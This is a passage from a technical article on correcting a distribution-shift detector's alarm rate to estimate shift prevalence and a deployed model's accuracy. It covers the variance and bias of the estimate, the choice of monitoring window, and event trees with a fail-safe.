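| Standard error, 100 verdicts | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.02 | 750 | 12,700 |

The weaker detector needs about 17 times as many verdicts to reach the same precision. With 100 verdicts, its 95% interval would typically run from zero to about 0.64, which is too wide to be of much use to the operator.

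Intervals that wide occur in practice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used language models to judge which of two chatbots people would prefer. The judges' J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and human labels for a tenth of the 400 to 500 comparisons in each set served as calibration data. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen formula always contained the true win rate, but their average width ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that use labelled examples drawn at random from the same data gave intervals about 0.3 wide, but an operator with no labels from deployment can't use those methods.

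Researchers have disagreed about whether you need an accurate classifier to estimate how common a class is from a corrected count. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, quotes one who said a major benefit of such corrections was that they worked with a much less accurate classifier, and others who thought accuracy was crucial. In Tasche's simulations, more accurate classifiers gave shorter confidence intervals, and the plain adjusted count gave the longest intervals of all the methods compared. A weak detector can still give an estimate that is right on average, but the sample must be large for the estimate to be useful.

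### Where the uncertainty comes from

Most of the variance in the HIV estimate of 2.4% that Edwards and colleagues calculated comes from a small calibration set. Of the three terms in the variance formula, the one for the 32 people known to be uninfected accounts for 80% of the total, the one for the 225 people in the survey for 20%, and the one for the 221 people known to be infected for about 0.01%.

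The test gave a false positive for one of the 32. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives and −1.0% with two. Surveying more people would have reduced this uncertainty only a little, because most of it came from the estimated false-positive rate. If that rate had been known exactly, the standard error would have been about 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.7.

Infected people contribute so little because the formula weights their term by p̂², which is tiny when the disease is rare. Likewise, while shift is rare, an extra ordinary calibration example usually improves precision more than an extra shifted one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten examples of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels according to the apparent error rates and the raw alarm rate. For the running example at a shift rate of 0.2, minimising the variance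 formula gives three ordinary examples for every shifted one. The gain is modest. With 2,000 calibration examples, the calibration part of the standard error falls from 0.011 with an equal split to 0.010.

The formulas also don't specify whether the operator is estimating the share of shifted inputs in this window or the long-run rate behind it. In the running example, with known error rates and 1,000 independent inputs, the standard error is 0.015 for the share in the window and 0.019 for the long-run rate. Tasche compared intervals for the two quantities and concluded that separate methods appeared unnecessary.

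But Tasche drew the inputs independently, and shift often comes in runs, such as during a snowstorm or a week with a faulty camera. If shift arrives in blocks of 50 inputs, a window of 1,000 contains only 20 blocks. At a long-run rate of 0.2, the share of shifted inputs then varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.09, even if the detector is perfect. An operator can still estimate the share in the current window well, but that estimate is not a precise forecast for later windows.

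### What happens when the assumed error rates are wrong

More data can't correct a mistaken TPR or TNR. Write ΔTPR and ΔTNR for the assumed value of each rate minus its true value, and J′ for the J computed from the assumed values. With unlimited verdicts, the error in the estimated shift rate is exactly

p̂ − p = [ (1 − p) · ΔTNR − p · ΔTPR ] / J′

Overstating the TPR makes the estimated shift rate too low. The previous section described a detector whose TPR fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when dusk scenes replaced snow scenes. With an FPR of 0.1 and a true shift rate of 0.4, that detector's alarm rate is 0.26. An operator who still assumes a TPR of 0.8 estimates the shift rate as (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.23. At every shift rate, the operator's estimate is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 57%, of the true value, so the absolute error grows with the shift rate.

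Overstating the TNR has the opposite effect, and the error is largest when there is no shift. Suppose the operator assumes a TNR of 0.95 when it is really 0.90. The detector flags 10% of an unshifted stream, but the operator expects only 5% and attributes the rest to shift. The estimated share of shifted inputs is then 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%.

A detector's sensitivity and specificity may well both be lower in the field. The two errors then partly cancel, and the estimate, like the raw alarm rate, is too high when shift is rare and too low when it is common. If both rates are overstated by the same amount, the errors cancel completely at a shift rate of 0.5.

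Dividing by J′ magnifies these mistakes, just as it magnifies the noise. If a developer measures a J of 0.22, the OfficeHome figure, but overstates the TNR by 0.05, the operator would conclude that 23% of an unshifted stream was shifted. On OfficeHome, the low J also magnifies the large errors in the TPR estimates. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues nevertheless report that, with batches of 32 images, at least one detector on each dataset generally estimated the shift rate to within 0.1.

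Correcting with the wrong values can be worse than not correcting. In the dusk example, the raw alarm rate of 0.26 is closer to the true shift rate of 0.4 than the corrected 0.23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports similar cases when researchers calibrate a language-model judge once and use the result to compare two models. In one simulation, the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model's answers. When its J on the second model's answers was 0.6, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

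Differences of that size also occurred in real data. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 on one model's answers to mathematics questions and 0.67 on another's. On biology questions, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. In one case from the biology tests, a corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. An operator who compares this month's shift rate with last month's runs the same risk, because a drop in the detector's TNR raises the alarm rate just as an increase in shift would.

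Even with the right error rates, the correction isn't always worth making on a small sample. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw alarm rate. At a shift rate of 0.2 in the running example, the raw rate is too high by 0.04 on average. With 100 verdicts, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, is 0.059 for the raw rate and 0.061 for the corrected estimate. With 1,000 verdicts, the errors are 0.042 and 0.019. Collecting more verdicts reduces the noise in the corrected estimate but doesn't remove the bias in the raw rate, so the correction is the better choice for anyone who keeps monitoring.

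### Estimates below zero or above one

The formula can give impossible estimates. The estimate is negative when the alarm rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate (0.1 in the running example) and greater than 1 when the alarm rate is above the assumed TPR (0.8 in the example).

Chance alone often produces a negative estimate when there is little or no shift. If nothing is shifted, a window of 100 verdicts contains ten false alarms on average, but about 45% of the time it contains fewer than ten, which makes the estimate negative. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case from 2020 in which 24 of 2,973 people tested for coronavirus antibodies in North Carolina (0.81%) were positive, but the test's estimated false-positive rate was 1.08%. The formula gives about −0.3%, which the researchers reported as 0%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.00%.

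Clipping, or truncation, replaces an impossible estimate with the nearest possible value. The true rate lies between 0 and 1, so moving an estimate from −0.03 to 0 always brings it closer to the true rate. But when shift is rare, clipping reduces the negative errors and leaves the positive ones, which makes the average estimate too high. In the running example with no shift and windows of 100 verdicts, the unclipped estimates average zero and the clipped ones average 0.017. For a detector with a J of 0.22, the clipped average is about 0.09. When nearly everything is shifted, clipping at 1 makes the average too low.

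Rosin and colleagues found this bias in simulations with 2,500 test results, 250 known negatives and 40 known positives. The clipped estimate was too high when the true prevalence was 5% or less and the test's specificity (its TNR) was 0.95 or less. Without clipping, the bias was below 0.002 in every scenario. Clipping can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In one scenario from a harder set of simulations, which also corrected for an unrepresentative sample, the true prevalence was 1%, but their method returned exactly zero 39% of the time, with intervals that were too narrow. Overall, its 95% intervals in that scenario contained the true prevalence only 59% of the time.

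Averaging clipped estimates over many windows doesn't remove the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) recommends averaging first and then clipping when estimating a different quantity that can't be negative. An operator who wants a monthly shift rate should likewise average the unclipped daily estimates and clip only the result.

Unclipped values also help check the detector. An estimate slightly below zero is probably noise, but one far below zero suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong. Edwards and colleagues point out that an observed rate rules out some combinations of error rates, and recommend excluding those from any analysis that tries a range of values. For example, a long-run alarm rate of 0.05 is incompatible with a TNR of 0.9 for any detector that does better than chance.

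In the extreme case, a detector raises no alarms at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions, which flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no alarms, the correction gives zero or less, whatever the error rates, and an operator who clipped the result to zero would conclude that no shift had occurred. For the detector in the running example, 100 verdicts without an alarm should occur only about three times in 100,000 even if nothing is shifted, so a window without alarms almost certainly means that the detector has stopped working as measured.

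*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured how many types of defect the checker caught, but the correction requires the share of individual conversation turns it caught, so the paper treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. A shift detector that gives one verdict per batch needs a TPR and TNR measured on batches of the same size, and the correction then estimates the share of shifted batches.

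### How long the window should be

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues store recent verdicts in a queue. Each new verdict replaces the oldest one, and the operator recalculates the estimate from the verdicts in the queue. A long queue reduces noise but includes old verdicts that may no longer describe current conditions.

Suppose the shift rate in the running example suddenly rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With a window of 1,000 verdicts, the estimate is only about 0.2 after 200 inputs and catches up fully after 1,000. A window of 100 catches up ten times as fast, but its standard error at the new rate is 0.071 instead of 0.023. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend short windows for systems that must stop as soon as risk exceeds a limit, and long windows for judging whether a system is worth deploying over the long term.

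The best length for gradual change follows from a short calculation. If the shift rate rises steadily by Δ per input, a window of n verdicts gives an average that lags by about nΔ/2. The variance from noise is V/n, where V = t(1 − t)/J². Adding the squared lag to the variance and minimising the total gives

n = (2V / Δ²)^(1/3)

If the shift rate is near 0.2 and rises by 0.1 over every 1,000 inputs, the best window in the running example is about 420 verdicts, with a typical error of 0.036. If the rate rises ten times as fast, the best window is about 90 verdicts. At the slower drift, a detector with a J of 0.22 needs about 1,000 verdicts, and its typical error is still 0.087. A weak detector therefore gives a noisier estimate that responds more slowly to change. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) derives the same dependence on Δ for estimating any average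 that drifts by a limited amount per period.

Operators rarely know in advance how fast conditions will change, so that paper compares each candidate window with the shorter ones inside it. If a window differs from a shorter one by more than noise would explain, the longer window probably contains outdated data. The window chosen this way is nearly as good as one chosen with knowledge of the rate of drift. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) avoids choosing a window by filtering out the noise with wavelets, which separate a signal into changes at different time scales.

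Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest a simpler option, giving recent verdicts more weight through exponential decay, but leave testing it to future work. If each verdict counts for 99% as much as the one after it, the estimate is as noisy as one from a plain window of 199 verdicts. After a sudden change, the weighted estimate covers 63% of the distance to the new value within 100 inputs, compared with 50% for the plain window. After 199 inputs, the plain window has reached the new value, while the weighted estimate has covered 86% of the distance.

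All of these methods need some verdicts before they can give a useful estimate. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a pilot study before deployment, which would supply an initial shift rate to use until the queue is full.

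## Turning the shift rate into an accuracy estimate

The corrected alarm rate is the last number required for the event tree. Developers have already measured the model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted inputs, so the operator can combine the three figures to estimate current accuracy. An error in any of them affects the estimate.

### Working through the tree

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate accuracy using a tree with two levels and therefore four paths. The last column shows the number of inputs on each path in the running example when a fifth of inputs are shifted.

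| Path | Probability | Per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct | (1 − p) · a_in | 744 |
| Ordinary, wrong | (1 − p) · (1 − a_in) | 56 |
| Shifted, correct | p · a_out | 50 |
| Shifted, wrong | p · (1 − a_out) | 150 |

The two correct paths total 794 inputs, which matches the 0.794 from the accuracy equation. For systems that act on alarms, the researchers also describe a larger tree that includes whether the detector raised an alarm.

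In use, the operator updates only the shift rate, while a_in and a_out keep their pre-deployment values. Putting the Rogan-Gladen formula into the accuracy equation shows how the estimate depends on the alarm rate:

estimated accuracy = a_in − D · (t − (1 − TNR)) / J

In the running example, D / J is 0.68 / 0.7, or 0.97. Each one-percentage-point rise in the alarm rate therefore lowers the estimated accuracy by about one point, even if the extra alarms are false.

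### The error in three terms

With hats on the values that the operator assumes or estimates, the estimated accuracy is (1 − p̂) · â_in + p̂ · â_out, and the truth is (1 − p) · a_in + p · a_out. To compare them, add and subtract (1 − p̂) · a_in + p̂ · a_out, which is the accuracy the model would have if the shift rate really were p̂. Collecting terms gives

error = −D · (p̂ − p) + (1 − p̂) · (â_in − a_in) + p̂ · (â_out − a_out)

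This is exact if D is the true accuracy gap. A positive error means the model looks better than it is. Overestimating the shift rate makes the estimated accuracy too low, because models normally do worse on shifted inputs. Overestimating accuracy on either shifted or unshifted inputs makes the estimate too high, in proportion to the share of inputs the operator assigns to that group.

If both conditional accuracies are right, only the shift-rate term remains. The table applies it to three mistakes from the previous section.

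| Mistake | True shift rate | Estimated shift rate | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected alarms, shift rare | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.862 | 0.814 | −0.048 |
| Uncorrected alarms, shift common | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.522 | 0.576 | +0.054 |
| TPR assumed to be 0.8, really 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.658 | 0.775 | +0.117 |

An operator who skips the correction will underestimate the model's accuracy when shift is rare and overestimate it when shift is common. Overstating the TPR is worse in this example, and it always makes the accuracy estimate too high. Overstating the TNR makes the estimate too low. If the operator assumes a TNR of 0.95 when the true value is 0.90, a model that receives no shifted inputs appears to have an accuracy of 0.885 instead of 0.93.

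The effect of such mistakes on the accuracy estimate depends on D / J, so a weak detector does less harm when the accuracy gap is small. The best detector on OfficeHome had a J of 0.22, lower than the best detector on any other dataset in the study. But the classifier was right on only 39% of ordinary images and about 18% of shifted ones, a gap of 0.21, so D / J is 0.95. On NICO++, the detector's J was 0.80 and the gap was 0.68, so D / J is 0.85. The same mistake in the assumed error rates would therefore distort the two accuracy estimates by similar amounts, although it would distort the OfficeHome shift rate nearly four times as much as the NICO++ shift rate.

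All three terms add sampling noise to the estimate. In the running example, with a shift rate of 0.2, a window of 1,000 verdicts and 1,000 calibration examples of each kind, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 0.017. With 100 examples of each kind, it is about 0.036. Both figures assume that the detector's errors are unrelated to the model's. Most of the noise comes from the shift rate. Most of the rest comes from a_in, because four-fifths of the inputs are ordinary.

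Developers can usually measure a_in well, but not perfectly. For each dataset, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on two separate sets of in-distribution images. The two accuracies differed by 0.01 on NICO++ and OfficeHome, 0.03 on the polyp images, and 0.04 on Office31 and the camera traps. This kind of error matters most when there is little shift, and it affects any estimate that relies on held-out accuracy.

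### When the calibration data are unrepresentative

The a_out term is harder to control. It disappears only if the shifted calibration data are as difficult for the model as the shifted inputs it receives after deployment, and a better detector does not ensure this.

The polyp images show how large the error can be. The model's accuracy was 0.90 on held-out images, 0.71 and 0.74 on two unfamiliar collections, and 0.33 on a third, called Etis-Larib. Suppose a developer calibrates on the two milder collections and assumes that accuracy on shifted images will be their average, 0.725, but the shifted images in deployment all resemble Etis-Larib. Even with a perfect detector, which makes p̂ equal to p, the estimate is too high by (0.725 − 0.33) · p, or about 0.4p. If half the images are shifted, the estimated accuracy is 0.81 and the true accuracy is 0.62.

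A valid shift rate can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't fall below the assumed a_out. In the polyp example, the estimate would never drop below 0.725, even if every image came from a source like Etis-Larib and the model was failing on two-thirds of them.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other datasets. The calculation leaves out one shifted context at a time and averages the accuracies that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report for the others. The table shows the left-out context with the largest error. The researchers list two shifted sets for the camera traps, and the model did equally well on both.

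| Dataset | Accuracy on shifted contexts | Context left out | Assumed a_out | True a_out | Error when the detector is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.31 | either | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Office31 | 0.05 | either | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| NICO++ | 0.24 to 0.27 | water | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02p |
| OfficeHome | 0.11 to 0.30 | product pictures | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.18p |
| Polyps | 0.33 to 0.74 | Etis-Larib | 0.73 | 0.33 | +0.40p |

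A single value of a_out works well for three of the datasets, partly because of how they were built. The NICO++ contexts, for instance, all come from one collection. The polyp images come from different medical centres and equipment, which is closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere.

A change in the mix of shifts can alter a_out and the TPR together. In the dusk example, dusk scenes, which the detector often misses, rose from a fifth to four-fifths of shifted inputs. Suppose the model is right on 20% of snow scenes and 45% of dusk scenes. Its average accuracy is still 0.25 on the calibration mix but 0.40 on the deployed mix. At a shift rate of 0.4, the true accuracy is then 0.718 and the estimate of 0.775 is only 0.057 too high, half the earlier error. The mistakes partly cancel because the detector misses more of the dusk scenes, which reduce accuracy less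 than snow scenes do.

If dusk scenes are harder than snow scenes, the mistakes add up. With an accuracy of 0.30 on snow and 0.05 on dusk, the calibration average is again 0.25, but the deployed average is 0.10. The true accuracy falls to 0.598, so the same estimate is 0.177 too high. The two cases cannot be told apart from the alarm log.

### Results with real detectors

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on all five datasets. They trained a ResNet101, a standard image classifier, on each of the four classification datasets, and a DeepLabV3+ network to outline polyps on the fifth. They counted an outline as correct if its intersection over union with the true outline (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover) was more than 0.5.

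The researchers then simulated deployment with streams of in-distribution batches, replacing each batch with a shifted one at a fixed probability. They varied this probability to cover different shift rates. The batches held 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 images. For each stream, they compared the tree's predicted accuracy with the model's actual accuracy, using the best of their six detectors for that dataset. Their baseline estimate was always the in-distribution validation accuracy.

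The tree's errors were typically between 0.01 and 0.1. It was no better than the baseline when shift was rare, but much better when shift was common.

This happens because the baseline in effect assumes a shift rate of zero, so its error is D · p, which is tiny when shift is rare. The tree does better only if its estimated shift rate is closer than zero to the true rate. For the detector in the running example, with known error rates and a window of 100 verdicts, the estimated shift rate is typically off by about 0.05, so the tree starts to beat the baseline when more than about 5% of inputs are shifted. With a J of 0.22, that threshold rises to about 23%. A window of 1,000 verdicts lowers the two thresholds to about 1.4% and 7%.

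The a_out term may explain why the product pictures in OfficeHome were an exception. The classifier was right on 30% of them and 39% of ordinary images, so the baseline, which assumes that nothing has changed, is too high by only 0.09p. A developer who calibrated on art and clip art would assume an accuracy of 0.12 on shifted images, and the tree's estimate would be too low by 0.18p. When a shift is mild, the baseline can therefore be more accurate than an estimate that assumes the wrong kind of shift.

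The baseline is also easy to beat when shift is common. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues considered a stronger baseline, the average of the model's accuracies on in-distribution and shifted test data. They rejected it because it assumes a shift rate of 0.5, which only moves the error to other shift rates.

A constant guess halfway between the two accuracies, the baseline they rejected, would still have been a harder test. If shift rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average error is D / 4, compared with D / 2 for the baseline they used. When images are judged one at a time, the halfway guess has an average error of 0.17 on NICO++ and 0.05 on OfficeHome, compared with 0.34 and 0.11 for the baseline they used. The tree's typical errors are well below 0.17, so the alarms clearly add information on NICO++. On OfficeHome, an error near the top of the reported range would be worse than the halfway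 guess.

### Why larger batches did not always help

Larger batches generally made the detectors more accurate but did not always improve the accuracy estimates. As batches grew, the estimation errors fell on NICO++ and the camera traps, stayed roughly level on the polyp images and Office31, and rose on OfficeHome.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues give several reasons. Larger batches may make the estimates of conditional accuracy more variable, because each batch contains diverse images. Better detection also brings diminishing returns beyond a certain point, and the effect of batch composition differs between datasets. The diminishing returns follow from the three-term formula, because a better detector reduces the shift-rate term but not the errors in the conditional accuracies.

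Batching also leaves fewer units to calibrate on. The polyp data contain 1,323 images, enough for at most 41 separate batches of 32. If a developer used all 41 batches to estimate an accuracy near 0.5, the standard error would still be 0.08.

The pass mark for a correct batch is near the bottom of the in-distribution range, which probably explains much of the difference between datasets. The pass mark turns gradual differences in accuracy into a nearly pass-or-fail result. Two contexts with slightly different accuracy can fall on opposite sides of it, and any two contexts far below it look identical even if their accuracies differ.

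On OfficeHome, the classifier is right on 39% of ordinary images, and a batch of 32 needs only six correct answers to pass. It averages 9.6 correct answers per batch on product pictures, 4.2 on art and 3.5 on clip art. If its errors are independent, about 95% of product batches pass, compared with 23% of art batches and 13% of clip-art batches. The next table compares the a_out error for single images and for batches of 32, again with a perfect detector and one context left out of calibration.

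| Context left out | Single images: assumed a_out | True | Error | Batches of 32: assumed a_out | True | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++, water | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polyps, Etis-Larib | 0.73 | 0.33 | +0.40p | 0.47 | 0 | +0.47p |
| OfficeHome, product | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.18p | 0.18 | 0.95 | −0.77p |

Moving from single images to batches removes the small a_out error on NICO++, changes the polyp error only slightly, and quadruples the OfficeHome error. The experiments showed the same trends, and the researchers attribute the OfficeHome increase to larger errors in the conditional accuracies. Real errors within a batch are probably not independent, so the figures are rough.

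Operators should therefore choose a batch size by its effect on the final accuracy estimate. They can check this effect by leaving out one shifted calibration set at a time. Choosing the size with the highest balanced accuracy would have been a mistake on OfficeHome.

### Splitting shifted inputs into accuracy bands

To reduce the a_out error, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose adding branches to the tree. The detector would sort inputs into bands of expected accuracy, or of expected loss (the quantity minimised in training), instead of treating all shifted inputs alike. They leave testing this to future work.

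Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues based the proposal on their earlier work on loss prediction, where they found that the features detectors use are often fairly strongly related to a network's loss. They trained a simple statistical model on artificially altered images to predict loss from those features, then tested it on real shifts. On polyp images, its predictions were off by 5% on average, equivalent to an error of 0.03 in intersection over union. This is encouraging because a single a_out works worst on the polyp data. However, it was a feasibility study, and the error could still be large on a collection like Etis-Larib even though the average was low.

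Torpmann-Hagen's doctoral thesis also uses more than a single yes-or-no verdict. Its abstract, in the Arctic University of Norway (UiT) announcement *Thesis Defense* (2026), describes several continuous measures of performance and calls the degree to which a network can interpret an input "a noisy surrogate for correctness".

With bands, overall accuracy is the sum of each band's share of the inputs multiplied by the model's accuracy in that band. The detector will sometimes choose the wrong band, so the operator has to correct its counts, as with alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes the standard procedure for any number of classes. Let **C** be the confusion matrix, a table in which each column gives the probabilities that the detector assigns an input from one true band to each of the possible bands. If **p** lists the true shares and **t** the shares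 that the detector reports, then

**t** = **C** · **p**, so **p̂** = **C**⁻¹ · **t**

With two bands, ordinary and shifted, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Suppose the polyp model receives 600 ordinary images, 100 mildly shifted ones and 300 severely shifted ones, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.725 and 0.33. Its true accuracy is 0.71. The detector labels 90% of ordinary images correctly and splits the rest evenly between the mild and severe bands. For both mildly and severely shifted images, it labels 60% correctly, 30% as ordinary and 10% as the other shifted band. An operator with only two branches, ordinary and shifted, calibrated on mild shift, would correctly estimate the shift rate at 0.4 but would estimate the accuracy at 0.83. With three bands and the correct confusion matrix, the accuracy estimate is 0.71 on average.

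The gain depends on how well the detector separates the bands. With 1,000 verdicts, the three-band estimate has a standard error of 0.013. If the detector put only 40% of shifted images in the right band and 30% in the wrong one, the standard error would be 0.038, even though it would distinguish shifted images from ordinary ones just as well. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) discusses an error bound that contains the inverse of a matrix's smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue approaches zero as classes become harder to tell apart. For a two-band confusion matrix, it is J. In the three-band example, it is 0.5 for the better detector and 0.1 for the worse one. More bands can describe the shifts more finely, but they leave fewer calibration examples for each band and are harder to tell apart.

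Using bands also requires the detector's confusion matrix to stay the same after deployment. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this holds when the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. This condition is hard to meet for a band such as "inputs on which the model has an accuracy of about 0.3". Blurred images and images from an unfamiliar endoscope might both belong in that band, yet the detector might recognise the blur as severe and mistake the other images for ordinary ones.

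Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs works for every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier. Even complete knowledge of the original labelled data and the new inputs is not enough, because the relation between inputs and correct labels may have changed. If a hospital changes which growths it counts as polyps, the model's accuracy changes even though the images and the detector's output stay the same.

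Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses neither accuracy bands nor shift rates. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on the whole validation set. The share of deployed inputs above that threshold is the accuracy estimate. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They also criticise methods that learn the relation between shift and accuracy from labelled shifted datasets. That relation may not hold for an unfamiliar shift, and they show such a failure on real data. Accuracy bands would have the same problem.

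*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) gives further evidence that the type of shift matters. One method it tested, LEAP, remained very stable even when the class proportions changed a lot. When the input distribution changed instead, LEAP was no better than a naive baseline, while the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues was among the best.

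Bands are therefore most promising for shifts that developers have already sampled but whose proportions will vary in use, such as a changing mix of known cameras or clinics. If the calibration data contain nothing as hard as Etis-Larib, a developer could try to fill the severe band with artificially degraded images, but would still need real examples to check that the detector also puts other severe shifts in that band.

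## When the detector's misses coincide with the model's errors

The estimates so far cover all of a model's outputs, with or without an alarm. But many systems act on alarms, for example by asking a person to check the input. People then use only the accepted outputs, those without an alarm, and need to know how often these are wrong. TPR and TNR do not determine this error rate, because a missed shift does harm only if the model also gets the input wrong.

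### An event tree with a fail-safe

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe a larger event tree in which an alarm triggers a fail-safe. The tree splits inputs by whether they are shifted, then by whether the detector raises an alarm, and finally by whether the model is correct. Its eight paths lead to four outcomes: a correct output is accepted, a wrong output is accepted, the fail-safe intervenes when the model would have been wrong (a necessary intervention), or it intervenes when the model would have been correct (an unnecessary one).

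The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 inputs in the running example at a shift rate of 0.4. It assumes that, within each row, the detector is equally likely to flag inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

| | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Unnecessary intervention | Necessary intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 502 | 38 | 56 | 4 |
| Shifted inputs | 20 | 60 | 80 | 240 |
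| All inputs | 522 | 98 | 136 | 244 |

People use 620 of the 1,000 outputs, and 15.8% of those are wrong. Without the fail-safe they would use all 1,000, and 34.2% would be wrong.

### Three detectors with the same TPR

A TPR of 0.8 means that the detector misses 80 of the 400 shifted inputs, but it doesn't determine how many of those 80 the model gets wrong. The next table compares this detector, A, with two others. Detector B is better at flagging shifted inputs that the model gets wrong, and detector C is better at flagging those that the model gets right. All three treat ordinary inputs the same way.

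| Detector | TPR where the model is wrong | TPR where the model is right | Missed and wrong | Missed and right | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 60 | 20 | 15.8% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 30 | 50 | 10.9% |
| C | 0.75 | 0.95 | 75 | 5 | 18.2% |

The model is wrong on three-quarters of shifted inputs, so the overall TPR is 0.8 in every row. Each detector raises 380 alarms per 1,000 inputs, so an operator could not use the alarm log to tell the detectors apart.

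The difference does not affect the estimate of overall accuracy when there is no fail-safe. Accuracy on shifted inputs is an average over the flagged and the missed ones:

a_out = TPR · (accuracy on flagged shifted inputs) + (1 − TPR) · (accuracy on missed shifted inputs)

With detector B, the model is right on 16% of the flagged shifted inputs and 62.5% of the missed ones. With detector C, the figures are 30% and 6%. In both cases the model is right on 25% of all shifted inputs, so all three detectors give the correct estimate of overall accuracy, 0.658.

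That holds only while the mix of shifts stays the same. Mixing kinds of shift can also link misses to errors, even when the two are unrelated within each kind. In the snow-and-dusk example, dusk scenes made up a fifth of the shifted inputs in the calibration data but 120 of the detector's 200 misses. If the model is right on 20% of snow scenes and 45% of dusk scenes, it gets 65% of the missed inputs wrong, and 14.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. If it is right on 30% of snow scenes and 5% of dusk scenes, it gets 85% of the missed inputs wrong, and 17.1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

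### The widest possible range

An operator who knows only the detector's and the model's separate error rates can still bound how many accepted outputs are wrong. Two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, the probability that both occur is at least the excess. These rules are called the Fréchet bounds, although they are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854.

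Let u be the share of shifted inputs that the detector misses and the model gets wrong. The limits are

max(0, 1 − TPR − a_out) ≤ u ≤ min(1 − TPR, 1 − a_out)

Similarly, let v be the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts and the model gets wrong:

max(0, TNR − a_in) ≤ v ≤ min(TNR, 1 − a_in)

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

[ (1 − p) · v + p · u ] / [ (1 − p) · TNR + p · (1 − TPR) ]

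In the running example, u ranges from 0, if the model is right on every missed input, to 0.2, if it is wrong on every one. The table gives the resulting range, assuming that the detector's verdicts on ordinary inputs are still unrelated to whether the model is correct, so that v = 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063.

| Shift rate | Wrong without a fail-safe | Wrong with detector A | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
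|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.8% | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| 0.4 | 34.2% | 15.8% | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| 0.8 | 61.4% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 50.8% |

The range widens as shift becomes more common. Detector A is closer to the upper limit than the lower one because a model that is wrong on most shifted inputs is also wrong on most of a random sample of them. An operator who assumes independence here could therefore be far too pessimistic but only somewhat too optimistic. If verdicts on ordinary inputs can also depend on correctness, the range at a shift rate of 0.4 is 0% to 19.7%.

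When the detector and the model are weak, the error rate among accepted outputs can vary much more. Take the OfficeHome accuracies from the previous section, 0.39 and 0.18, and assume that the detector's TPR and TNR are both 0.61. At a shift rate of 0.4, between 41% and 100% of accepted outputs could be wrong. Without a fail-safe, 69% of outputs would be wrong, so we can't tell from the separate error rates of the detector and the model whether the fail-safe makes the accepted outputs more accurate.

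Doctors face the same problem when they give two tests in sequence. If each test has only been studied alone, the simplest approach, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, is to make the strong assumption that the results are independent given the patient's true condition. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* instead adds a covariance, which measures how much the tests' results vary together, and caps it by the same rule as above. Its simulations set the covariance halfway between zero and its upper limit. Doing the same for misses and errors on shifted inputs in the running example gives 17.4%. But the framework allows only positive dependence, so it would rule out detector B.

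### Why misses and errors are related

A shift detector's misses could plausibly fall mostly on the model's errors or mostly on its correct predictions. The model is usually less confident when it is wrong, so a softmax detector would resemble B, but it misses any shifted input on which the model is confidently wrong.

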